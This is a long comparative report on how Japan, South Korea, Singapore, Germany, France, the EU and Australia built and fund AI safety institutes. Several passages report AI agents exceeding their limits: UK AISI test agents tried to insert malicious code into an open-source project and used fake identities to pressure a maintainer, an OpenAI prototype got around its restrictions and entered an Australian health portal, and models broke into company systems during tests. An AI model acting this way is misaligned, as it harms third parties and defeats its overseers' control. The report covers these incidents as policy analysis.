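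The staffing targets don't quite match either. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028, with no date for the prime minister's 200. To speed up staffing, the Cabinet Office began asking other ministries in February to lend the institute 13 officials for a year or two. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification, three on AI security, and three on administration. The institute is hiring researchers and engineers directly, and its ability to do its own testing will depend on them.

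The party committee also wanted to change the institute's relationship with IPA. It asked for the freedom to pay specialists more than civil servants earn, which matters if Japan wants to match UK AISI. It also asked for the Cabinet Office to become one of the institute's supervising ministries and provide regular funding together with METI. Currently, Cabinet Office money can reach IPA indirectly. In one project on guides and benchmarks, the Cabinet Office transfers money to METI, METI grants it to IPA, and IPA hires private companies to do part of the work.

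Joint supervision requires a change in the law. The Cabinet Office said in April that it needed to study the question by the end of spring, but in July J-AISI still listed only METI and the Digital Agency as supervisors. Two weeks later the cabinet revised the national AI plan, partly with Anthropic's Mythos in mind, and promised to strengthen the institute drastically, according to Jiji Press' *サイバー攻撃対策「不断に強化」*. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reported that Takaichi told an international meeting on AI security on 9 November that Japan was reviewing the AI law and related rules. She also promised to use the institute's expertise to work with other countries on risk assessment, although Japan did not sign the meeting's statement. A firmer legal basis is possible, but for now the institute has political backing and a large one-off payment.

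Funding alone won't give J-AISI access to new models. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic to share information about evaluations, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. These terms don't commit Anthropic to providing models before release. The party committee hopes that the world's developers will one day commission J-AISI to test models before they announce them. The Cabinet Office plans, more modestly, to build a test environment and then evaluate new products from companies with agreements like Anthropic's.

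### South Korea's place in the statute book

Unlike Japan's institute, South Korea's has a basis in statute. Then-president Yoon Suk Yeol promised an institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it opened on 27 November inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, came from Seoul Women's University.

A month after the opening, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. Under Article 12, as the Assembly passed it, the science minister may operate an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and to maintain trust in it. The institute's listed tasks are to analyse risks, study policy, develop evaluation criteria and methods, work on safety technology and standards, cooperate with other countries, and support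 the safety duties that the Act places on developers of very large models. The government may cover the costs within its budget.

This is a more secure basis than a ministerial decision. A future minister could close the institute without repealing anything, but would have to explain why a task that parliament had written into law no longer needed doing. Still, the wording in both places is "may", so the Act doesn't oblige the minister to run an institute or guarantee it a budget. Most of the listed tasks are ones that any AI safety institute would do. The clearest addition is the support for large developers' safety duties, which connects the institute to the enforcement of a law without making it the enforcer.

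The Act hasn't brought much funding for AI safety. The science ministry plans to spend under ₩30 billion (about $22 million) on AI safety and trust in 2027, and more than ₩6 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure, a ratio of 224 to 1. In *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026), Park Jong-jin reports calls for more safety funding. If the safety figure includes all the ministry's funding for the institute, the institute can't receive more than $22 million from the ministry and probably receives a good deal less. But even half that sum would match the budget of US CAISI, so the ratio reflects South Korea's enthusiasm for AI infrastructure more than an unusually small budget for the institute.

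Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov't barely dips toe* gives an even starker figure: only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 address potential harms. That count is less useful here because it includes only projects that directly mention the adverse effects of AI. A ministry official told the newspaper that the number would be higher if it included projects on safety and reliability.

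Legislators introduced nine amendments to the Act between late June and early August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and a third would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before using AI. If the first became law, someone would have to assess which models were dangerous enough to designate, and the institute would be an obvious candidate. This role would probably change its work more than Article 12 has.

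### Korean models and Korean clients

The South Korean institute has clearer domestic users than the Japanese one. In November 2026 its director described its first two years to Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. The institute had carried out the safety assessment for the government's programme to develop South Korea's own foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. It had also taken part in assessments for Kakao, a large internet company, and for the National Assembly before each put AI to use.

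The foundation-model programme gives the institute a role in one of the government's main AI policies. Kakao became a client even though it could have seen an assessment as a nuisance. The National Assembly, another client, writes the AI law and votes on the budget. These clients show that organisations in South Korea want the institute's work, but Kim Myung-joo did not say what the assessments found or whether they led anyone to fix a fault or delay a launch.

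Part of the demand comes from language. The same model can get different safety results in Korean and English, so a good score abroad doesn't establish that it is safe for Korean users. The Network's multilingual exercises also suggest that results vary by language. The institute can therefore offer Korean-language testing that the British and American institutes can't easily supply.

Its methods are moving closer to British ones. The director said that asking a model fixed questions reveals little about what an agent will do, and that evaluators need to watch it use tools in a simulated environment until it finishes a job. For cyber risk, he wants to test whether a model can find a weakness, get into a system and reach a target, as well as whether it can solve separate security puzzles. These tests take longer and need many runs, so they use a lot of computing power. He has asked the government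 for a facility cut off from outside networks, with computers and testing tools that South Korean companies could share. He also wants private firms to take on specialised evaluations, because an expert on whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals may know nothing about whether it gets teenagers addicted.

ETRI did not solve the institute's problem of getting access to companies' models. The institute's director listed "model access rights" as the main unfinished task and said companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to test something. He hopes to get access through diplomacy and new rules. The institute also can't approve a product or stop its launch. It provides evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do.

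South Korea's institute is moving closer to everyday complaints, whereas British ministers narrowed their institute's work to the most serious risks. The Korean institute wants to open a website, perhaps in early 2027, where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. The institute and the science ministry have also recruited 80 members of the public to report errors and dangers, which the institute checks and shares with the companies concerned. Interviewed on the day of the national university entrance exam, the director gave the example of cheating with AI glasses that look like ordinary ones.

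This could win the institute a public following that few technical bodies have. It could also duplicate the work of the Korea Media and Communications Commission, which already has ₩278 million for a platform where people can report AI errors, rights violations and criminal misuse, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. A small institute that works on exam cheating also has less time to work on cyber-attacks.

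### Singapore's university centre

Singapore moved fastest because it used an existing research centre. In May 2024, without an Act of parliament, it designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. Two public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the National Research Foundation, had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general, not specifically for AI safety. Lam Kwok Yan, a computer scientist at the university, led the centre when it took on the new role.

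Singapore gave an existing centre a new title, and within six months the country was helping to lead the Network's joint testing exercises, which suggests that the change was more than a copied name. The centre's host already had researchers working on related problems, and the government already had people building test tools. Japan, by contrast, created a new unit that still could not carry out its own evaluations two years later.

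As a university centre, Singapore's institute can study how to test a model, but companies there look to the Infocomm Media Development Authority for guidance on how to behave. The authority also set up the AI Verify Foundation, which launched Moonshot, the platform that Singapore used in the joint exercises. It is therefore hard to separate the institute's work from the authority's. That may not matter much while the two cooperate, but it makes the institute harder to judge by its own staff or budget.

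Singapore's institute is best known for the ten-language test of February 2025, which it led with Japan. The most useful result for Singapore was probably that a warning in Malay, one of the country's four official languages, didn't always stop the models from giving harmful instructions. A local company that wants to offer a chatbot in Malay can run similar checks on it with the free data on Moonshot.

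The known users are mostly other institutes, though. Besides the joint exercises, the South Korean institute has worked with Singapore on a study of how to evaluate agents' safety. Unusually, there is clearer evidence of the Singapore institute's influence abroad than at home, where it is harder to show that a particular bank, hospital or ministry did something differently because of the multilingual test. The use of open tools is hard to trace, since a company can download them without telling anyone.

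### How much of British testing they copied

In its April 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the world's institutes into three groups. Britain and the United States build testing capacity inside government to keep a technical edge, the European Union relies on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through open-source tools and their research communities. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to combine the best of all three approaches, which is a lot to ask of an institute that had only just started to grow beyond 31 people. Companies and officials would develop benchmarks together, the government would become able to run tests, and the institute would give technical advice on both voluntary rules and binding law.

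The work so far is less tidy than those categories.

| | Testing advanced models | Local languages | Guidance for companies | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Planned; could not run its own evaluations as of April 2026 | Checks on Japanese output planned with the new money | Its main product so far | Advises on international AI standards and helps adapt one for Japan |
| South Korea | Assesses domestic models; must negotiate access to others | Tests in Korean | Wants a shared test facility for companies | Wants other countries to accept its results |
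| Singapore | Leads joint tests of existing models | Co-led the ten-language test | Free tools that companies can run themselves | Provides test tools with international standards in mind |

South Korea has come closest to the British practice of testing models for a government that has a use for the results, though it mostly tests domestic models. Early access to domestic models may be the easiest kind for a middle power to get. The South Korean government is backing the companies in its foundation-model programme, so it has far more influence over them than over Anthropic. Japan could do something similar, because Takaichi has also ordered work on a domestic foundation model for robots and other machines. But neither government would learn much from such tests about the most capable American models, which are the ones that made the Japanese cabinet revise its plan.

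Singapore copied the technical side of British testing without the secrecy. It works with models that others can obtain and publishes much of the material, so its methods are easy to reuse, but it gains no special knowledge of unreleased systems. Japan copied the British institute's organisation first and left testing for later. It turned to guidance partly by choice, since its founding tasks included drawing up standards, but the Cabinet Office's criticism makes clear that it also wrote guides because it lacked the resources to do much else.

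Standards could give all three institutes a role that doesn't depend on American companies. J-AISI describes Singapore's test tools as aimed at international standardisation, and has itself given technical advice on the ISO/IEC 42000 series of international AI standards. The South Korean institute wants to align its methods with those of other countries so that a company can test a product once and use the result elsewhere. That would give companies selling in several Asian markets a practical reason to use a national institute, even one that never gets access to frontier models before release.

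The Japanese and South Korean institutes are some way from accepting each other's test results. They held their first joint technical workshop only on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants from the two countries, as Kanehiro Akinai reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026). The South Koreans presented their policy research, model evaluations and red-teaming of multimodal systems. Accepting each other's results would be a much bigger step, because a Japanese ministry would then have to rely on a judgement made in South Korea about a product used in Japan.

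## Institutes built from existing agencies in Germany and France

Germany and France also built their institutes from existing agencies, but unlike Japan and South Korea, neither chose a single host. France grouped four public bodies under a common name in January 2025. Germany started with two regulators in August 2026 and postponed most other decisions. Both countries belong to the European Union, whose AI Office has legal powers that no national institute has over the developers of large models.

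### Mythos and the German decision

Germany signed the Seoul Statement in May 2024 but did not decide to establish an AI safety institute until June 2026. People outside government proposed one first. In March 2025, a German centre on AI risks filed Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025) in parliament's lobbying register. The paper called for an independent scientific institute without regulatory powers. In October 2025, a group of researchers proposed a broader design, which Pralle, Frei and colleagues mention in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026).

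Claude Mythos Preview probably did more to change the German government's position than either proposal. Anthropic's model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in some programs for decades, and the government at first had no access to it, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) links the wider public interest in an institute to a debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the German financial system.

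The episode showed that Germany had to prepare for attacks made with a model its experts couldn't examine, and that it had no comparable model to defend itself with. KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), a lobbying entry by an association of German AI companies, asks for a national institute and also for German and European AI systems that can detect and repel attacks. The second request is much more expensive. An institute can tell ministers how dangerous Mythos is, if Anthropic lets it test the model, but it can't defend a bank against an attack.

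On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided to set up an institute. The decision seems to have dealt mainly with what advanced models mean for the country's cybersecurity. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, was more ambitious. He wanted world-class experts to test new models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government, and he cited the British institute as an example to follow.

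The institute formally started work in Berlin on 31 August under the name AISI Deutschland. A spokesperson for the digital ministry had reportedly said at the beginning of the month that its core was already operating. For now it is a "virtual" institution, meaning it uses the people and structures of two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur).

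### What Germany took from Britain

The most detailed plan for a German copy of UK AISI is Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026). Bitkom is an association of more than 2,300 digital companies, including nearly all global ones, so the institute could end up testing some of its members' models. Bitkom wants the institute to work like a start-up inside government and to follow the British example as closely as possible.

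| | UK AISI | Bitkom's proposal | AISI Deutschland so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Most serious risks of advanced models | The same, leaving out labour, consumer and data protection and AI ethics | Security and safety of advanced models, with a wider remit to come |
| Home | Directorate of one ministry | State-owned company attached to the digital ministry | Two agencies, with two ministries in the lead |
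| Money | About £66 million a year | At least €100 million for the first two years, then at least €75 million a year | No long-term plan as of late October 2026 |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | A technical leader of international standing first, who then recruits a founding team | Existing capacity at the two agencies |
| Regulatory powers | None | None | None of its own, but both agencies have them |

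The British budget figure comes from Pralle and colleagues and is slightly above the £60 million that the Associated Press comparison implies. Bitkom also says UK AISI has over 250 employees. The institute itself claims more than 100 technical staff, so the two staff figures are consistent only if a large share of its employees do other work.

The German government has adopted the British institute's purpose and its lack of regulatory powers, but it has not yet matched its funding or pay, or put a single ministry in charge. Britain had £100 million and a task force before it had an institute, and according to Bitkom the then prime minister personally helped recruit the first leading experts. Germany announced its institute first and will look for experts later. It had decided to create the institute but had not yet built the capability when Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel said in June that Germany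 was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France.

Bitkom also believes that developers voluntarily give UK AISI their unreleased models because its research is excellent and its expertise is useful to them. This explanation is probably true but incomplete, since in September the White House asked companies to withhold their models from the British despite the quality of that research. The day before that news broke, a deputy director of UK AISI was due to discuss the German institute with officials from both host agencies, according to the programme for AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026). Even if a German institute copied UK AISI's approach, its access to models could still depend on a decision in Washington.

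### Two agencies for two kinds of safety

German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both security and safety, but the government has divided the two between separate agencies. BSI, the cybersecurity agency, handles security, which means protecting an AI system and its data from attack and misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur, best known for regulating energy and telephone networks, handles safety. According to dpa-AFX, safety concerns unintended errors, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical system overlooking a tumour.

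This division suits ordinary products better than frontier models. dpa-AFX cites the cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real companies' computers during tests. Nobody intended the break-ins, so they look like a safety failure, but the result was a cyber-attack. Chemical and biological weapons also fit the division poorly. A chatbot that explains how to make anthrax is being misused, which would make it BSI's responsibility, but BSI specialises in computers. UK AISI can put experts in chemistry and hacking on the same team.

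Both hosts are also regulators. The Bundesnetzagentur is the central coordinator for enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany, and it supervises AI in product sectors that previously had no regulator. Existing authorities continue to supervise their own areas, such as finance and the media, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security.

Pralle and colleagues think this could scare developers off, because a company that voluntarily shows the institute a weakness in its model might fear that the Bundesnetzagentur would use the information to ask the European Commission to take action. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and keep anything about a particular developer to itself. That is hard while the institute consists of the two agencies, because the officials would have to keep secrets from colleagues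 and perhaps from their own superiors.

BSI has said that the institute is not meant to regulate or supervise markets, which may reassure some companies. OpenAI does not seem worried so far. In *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), filed in the lobbying register on 5 August, it supports a German institute and offers to share its experience from abroad. But AI companies have an interest in what kind of institute tests them, so the filing is weak evidence that OpenAI would share an unreleased model with the German government.

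### A narrow or a wide remit

Bitkom wants an institute that studies only frontier models. It would look at cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, mass manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It would mainly produce tests and regular situation reports for the chancellery, the security council and the ministries. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a wider institute that also covers privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in jobs, healthcare, public services and policing.

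The case for a narrow remit is partly practical. Other German authorities already handle data protection and workers' rights, and a new institute with a few dozen experts could easily spend all its time on these issues. Pralle and colleagues also warn that companies may withhold their models from a scientific partner that could later become something closer to a regulator.

However, most Germans are more likely to encounter AI in a job application or a hospital than in a bioweapons plot, so an institute that studies only rare disasters may struggle to find users outside the security ministries. The South Korean institute, by contrast, takes on everyday complaints. Not all business groups want a narrow institute. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's big product-testing organisations, wants the new institute to connect research with practical testing. Its members are already building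 a business in AI testing.

The government is leaning towards the wider version but hasn't defined it. It has promised a second phase in which the institute will have more capacity, cover more subjects, assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and pass security findings on to companies and civil society. Adding opportunities looks like a mistake, because officials who have to both promote a technology and warn about it will come under pressure to do more promoting, and Germany has other bodies for promoting AI.

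Even a narrow institute would have to decide which models to work on. Pralle and colleagues argue that it should look beyond the general-purpose models covered by the EU's rules, because a specialised model trained on genomes might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also concede that too broad a definition of "frontier" would divide the institute's attention among too many models.

### Pay and the state-owned company

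German law makes it hard to hire the experts Wildberger wants. Under a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot*, a body that depends on federal funding may not pay its staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Bitkom says that mission and technical excellence will attract the best people more than pay will, but that the institute must still be able to pay above the public scales.

Bitkom and Pralle et al. both favour a limited company (GmbH) owned entirely by the federal government. Their precedent is SPRIND, the state-owned company that funds high-risk inventions. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay above the usual limit when it has compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry over 30% of its annual federal funding to the next year and move money between projects within the approved purposes. The same freedom would suit an institute whose testing priorities can change within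 weeks.

The legal form alone would achieve little of this. A cabinet decision could create the company quickly, but exempting it from the pay limits would require an Act of parliament, and so, under Bitkom's plan, would access to classified information. A company founded before the Act would still be bound by the existing pay limits. In principle a company isn't necessary, since UK AISI is an ordinary part of a ministry and pays up to £145,000. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a German public authority could get similar freedoms.

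A GmbH would not guarantee independence either. As the sole shareholder, the government would appoint the managing director and could give instructions. This would keep the institute accountable to elected ministers, but it would also let a new government redirect it, much as the Trump administration redirected the American centre. Wählisch recommends stable funding, published research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, which would probably protect the institute better than any legal form.

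### Berlin, at least for the first phase

The debate over the institute's site was livelier than the one over its budget. Saarland offered to help with the rent and pointed to Saarbrücken's university, its DFKI site, the CISPA cybersecurity centre and two Max Planck institutes. Bavaria wanted Munich. In dpa's *Mehring fordert*, its digital minister, Fabian Mehring, noted that the federal government mainly wanted access to very powerful models and promised that the institute would get the right network in Munich "from the first day". Locating it there would have done little to persuade Anthropic or the US government to grant that access. Individual members of parliament suggested Dresden and Darmstadt.

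The digital ministry, the interior ministry and the chancellery chose Berlin, probably to keep the institute close to the government, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026). If the institute's main job is advising ministers, sometimes at short notice and with classified papers, Berlin is the sensible choice. It may also be the easiest city to recruit foreigners to. But the decision covers only the first phase. Germany traditionally spreads federal bodies across the country, and Saarland's economy minister has said his state will try again for the second phase.

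### What should happen after a dangerous finding

Nobody has yet specified who must act if the institute finds that a new model can break into a German power company. Wählisch asks which authority could demand a fix, when BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the European AI Office would have to get involved, and when the public should be told. He warns that without an agreed procedure, the institute could produce impressive research that has no effect.

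His advice conflicts with that of Pralle and colleagues, who want a barrier between the institute and the regulators so that developers will trust it. The barrier makes sense for most test results, which are provisional, because a company will share more if it can fix a fault before a regulator hears about it. His advice is better when the institute finds a serious and immediate danger, since confidentiality would then protect the company at the public's expense. The government could write down in advance which findings the institute must report, to whom, and how long the company has to respond, so that developers would know the terms before they handed over a model. Some might refuse them, but an institute that may never warn anyone is of limited use to the state.

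The German institute will also need rules for its own conduct. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. It discovered the problem itself, disclosed it publicly and set out to change its testing practices. Wählisch wants the German institute to have continuous monitoring, strict limits on outside access and an independent review of serious incidents from the start.

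### No long-term plan by November

The Berlin decision has not led to further decisions. The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reports that on 27 October the government told parliament it had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or finances and would expand it step by step. In another answer that month, the government said that BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not run its own tests on the model. Anthropic had announced Mythos more than six months earlier, and Wildberger had given the institute the job of testing such models.

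mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarises that answer, also mentions up to €250 million for secure AI. This could easily pass for the institute's budget, but it is for a framework contract for AI platforms that the government itself would use. The government also has no plans for a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, although situation reports are among the main things that Bitkom wants from the institute.

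The federal budget for 2027 may not clearly show the institute's funding. Only three of the more than 80 lines in the digital ministry's main budget mention AI, and much of the federal spending on AI is in lines that also pay for other things, according to *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* (2026), an article by the digital-rights outlet Netzpolitik. Money for the institute could be in one of those shared lines or in BSI's budget, where outsiders would have trouble finding it.

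On 13 November the opposition Greens asked parliament to make the institute a capable and independent testing body and to give the BSI more people, money and equipment. They also called for binding safety requirements for autonomous systems and for AI that develops other AI. Members debated the motion and sent it to committee, as the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) records. Opposition motions seldom pass, but this one requires the digital affairs committee to discuss what the institute is for.

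AISI Deutschland would therefore do poorly on most measures of an institute. It may be too early to hold that against it, since it is only three months old and BSI has expertise in cybersecurity. Its lack of a plan is more worrying than its lack of results. Good candidates for technical director will want to know the salary, budget and legal form before they apply.

### France's four agencies under one name

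France's institute is the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence, or INESIA. The government announced it on 31 January 2025, days before it hosted a world summit on AI in Paris. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. They coordinate four existing bodies:

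- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency and BSI's French counterpart.
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science.
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and product testing.
- PEReN, a team of data scientists who help French regulators to examine online platforms.

The government created INESIA without legal personality, so it can't sign an employment contract or hold money in its own name. The people who do its work stay on their employers' payrolls, and project money has to go through a member or a ministry. This arrangement makes INESIA cheap to start and easy to abandon. It also makes the institute's size hard to measure, because an Inria researcher may spend one month on INESIA's work and the next on something else.

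Still, France chose INESIA's members well. Germany's institute began with two regulators, whereas France's includes a research institute with its own AI scientists and a product-testing laboratory. INESIA could therefore help with real evaluations almost immediately. France took part in the Network's multilingual exercise weeks after the announcement, and by July 2025 it was running models in the Network's exercise on agents. It later advised other Network members to start with the decision that a test could change, which suits an institute that has to borrow all of its experts' time.

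INESIA's tasks are to analyse risks to national security, evaluate the performance and reliability of models, and support the enforcement of AI rules. The last task marks a difference from Germany, where almost everyone wants to keep the institute away from enforcement. The French arrangement should help findings reach people who can act on them, since ANSSI and PEReN already work with ministries and regulators. It could also make developers more careful about what they show INESIA, for the reasons Pralle and colleagues give in the German case.

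As with Singapore, INESIA's work is easier to trace abroad than at home. If a French ministry rejects a chatbot on ANSSI's advice, ANSSI will probably get the credit even if the work was part of INESIA. The shared name helps France at international meetings, where its agencies need to speak with one voice, but does less to build INESIA's own reputation in Paris.

### What the EU AI Office leaves to national institutes

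The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

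This means Germany and France do not need a national body that can compel OpenAI to act, and they could not give one that power over general-purpose models. Repeating the AI Office's compliance checks in Berlin and Paris would also waste scarce experts' time.

National institutes still have a good deal of other work. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security, and the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole. Pralle and colleagues conclude that a German institute should study questions the AI Office has less reason to ask, such as how exposed Germany is to a new model. A flaw in software that only German hospitals use might never count as a European risk, but it would matter a great deal to the German interior minister. The Act also lets the Commission bring in independent experts to evaluate a model, so national testers might do some of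 this work if they are independent enough to qualify.

The AI Office's powers are also weakest before a model reaches the European market, the stage at which UK AISI has been most useful. In June the EU was still seeking access to frontier models for cybersecurity tests, with no officially confirmed success, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*. The AI Office can only request access to an unreleased model, as other bodies do, and a company may prefer to grant it to a body that can't fine it later.

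That is the best argument for a national institute without regulatory powers inside the EU, and for moving the German one out of the Bundesnetzagentur. The danger to companies is limited, though, once a model is on the European market, because the Commission can then demand the information directly and a leak from Germany would mostly help it decide what to ask for. Developers have more to fear from a leak about a model they haven't released. Until Germany can offer them a separate institute with clear confidentiality rules, it will rely heavily on what the British and other partners choose to share about such models.

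## Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada each fund their own AI safety institute, and each has an agreement with Britain to share methods, findings and possibly staff. Canada's institute opened in November 2024 and Australia's in June 2026. Australia's had been running for 16 days when an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. The Australian government now wants to require frontier developers to submit their models for independent evaluation by the institute.

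### Eighteen months from Seoul

Australia signed the Seoul Statement in May 2024 but did not announce an institute until 25 November 2025. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. He lost the job after the 2025 election, and the government gave up on an AI Act, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. An institute was a part of the safety agenda that ministers could still deliver, because they could set it up inside the industry department without a new law.

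In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, his assistant minister for technology, argued that Australians needed confidence in AI before they would use it. They did not mention Seoul or present the institute as fulfilling a promise.

Australia had reason to worry about public confidence in AI. In a survey of 47 countries that Charlton cited in his *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Although Australia borrowed its solution from abroad, many people at home already cared about the problem.

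### What the campaigners can claim

Good Ancestors, a charity run by Greg Sadler, coordinates the campaign Australians for AI Safety, so the two are largely the same effort. Before the 2025 election, the campaign published an open letter asking for an independent safety institute and an AI Act. The government set up an institute, but inside a ministry, and dropped the Act around the same time.

The evidence that the campaign caused this is circumstantial. Information Age said the announcement followed years of advocacy by many groups and individuals. The Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had also asked for an institute, and Toby Walsh, a prominent AI researcher, had said the country "desperately" needed one. The ministers credited none of them by name. A government that wanted AI investment would probably have listened to the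 Business Council even without a campaign about extreme risks.

A better test of the specialists' influence is whether the government took their advice on what kind of institute to build, and it did so only in part. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland wanted a leader who concentrated on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley. His colleague Alexander Saeri wanted the institute to focus on frontier risks and have enough money for computing power. The government appointed Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, who plans to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially harms to marginalised people. This wider remit may win the institute more users in Australia, but the institute has very little money to carry it out.

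### A$29.4 million over four years

Australia's institute has a budget of A$29.4 million over four years, according to *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026). This is about A$7.4 million a year, or roughly US$5 million, half of what US CAISI gets. Singapore's institute has around A$11 million a year. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, also puts UK AISI's allocation in the 2025 spending review at around A$460 million, which fits the estimate of £60 million a year if it covers about four years.

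Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed spending far more, up to A$100 million a year, in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026). That would come close to matching Britain. She argued largely on economic grounds that Australia could lead a growing industry in AI safety. That is a lot to expect from one institute, but the present budget is hard to defend on any grounds. If each employee cost A$200,000 a year, the budget would pay for 37 people and no computing power.

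The institute has recruited experienced staff despite its modest budget. In July Charlton told the AI Safety Forum in Sydney that the team included people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind, and that Professor Paul Salmon was about to start as head of safety science research. In September Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department, told a parliamentary inquiry that the institute had also hired Australians who were working in Silicon Valley. Such people could earn several times as much elsewhere, which suggests that the work itself attracts them. Neither Charlton nor Wilson said how many staff the institute had.

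The institute is also working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what happens when many AI agents interact. The group may go wrong even if each agent follows its rules, much as careful drivers can still cause a traffic jam. A false statement or a hidden instruction can also pass from one agent to the next. The partners are developing a framework for spotting such risks, since no single company can see the whole system.

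CSIRO, the national science agency, leads the second project, which is on how people can check the work of AI systems more capable than current ones. The institute and British partners support it, and Charlton expected results by the end of 2026.

He also said that the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He named neither the models nor the partners, so it is hard to know how much of the testing the institute did itself. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* reported that Anthropic had signed a memorandum with the Australian government that provides for sharing findings about its models' capabilities and for joint safety evaluations with the institute.

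### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI prototype still in training got around its restrictions and entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance. It reached a section that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a general address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

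The direct harm was small. According to Mayger (2026) in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, the agent did not get sensitive personal data. The information it took has since become public. It is unclear whether the agent's entry broke any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The federal police said in November that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they had not opened an investigation.

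But the episode embarrassed the government over its new safety policy. In his July speech, Charlton had urged the country to get ahead of misbehaving AI "while it's still confined to the testing lab". When he spoke, nobody in Canberra knew that an agent had left the lab and entered his government's website less than a month earlier.

More pre-release testing would probably not have helped, because institutes with pre-release access see models when they are nearly finished, and this one was still in training. To catch such an incident, the institute would have needed someone inside OpenAI or a prompt report from the company. The intelligence agencies were no better placed to catch it. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, said in September that it was learning about escaped agents "largely through media reporting and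 voluntary conversations".

Australia was already turning towards regulation before anyone in government knew about the portal. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that a new Office of AI in his department would draft mandatory standards, with a bill expected in early 2027, as Information Age reported in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August. The breach gave the standards an Australian case to address. It also gave the institute a possible role that Charlton had not mentioned in July, when he stressed that it was not a regulator.

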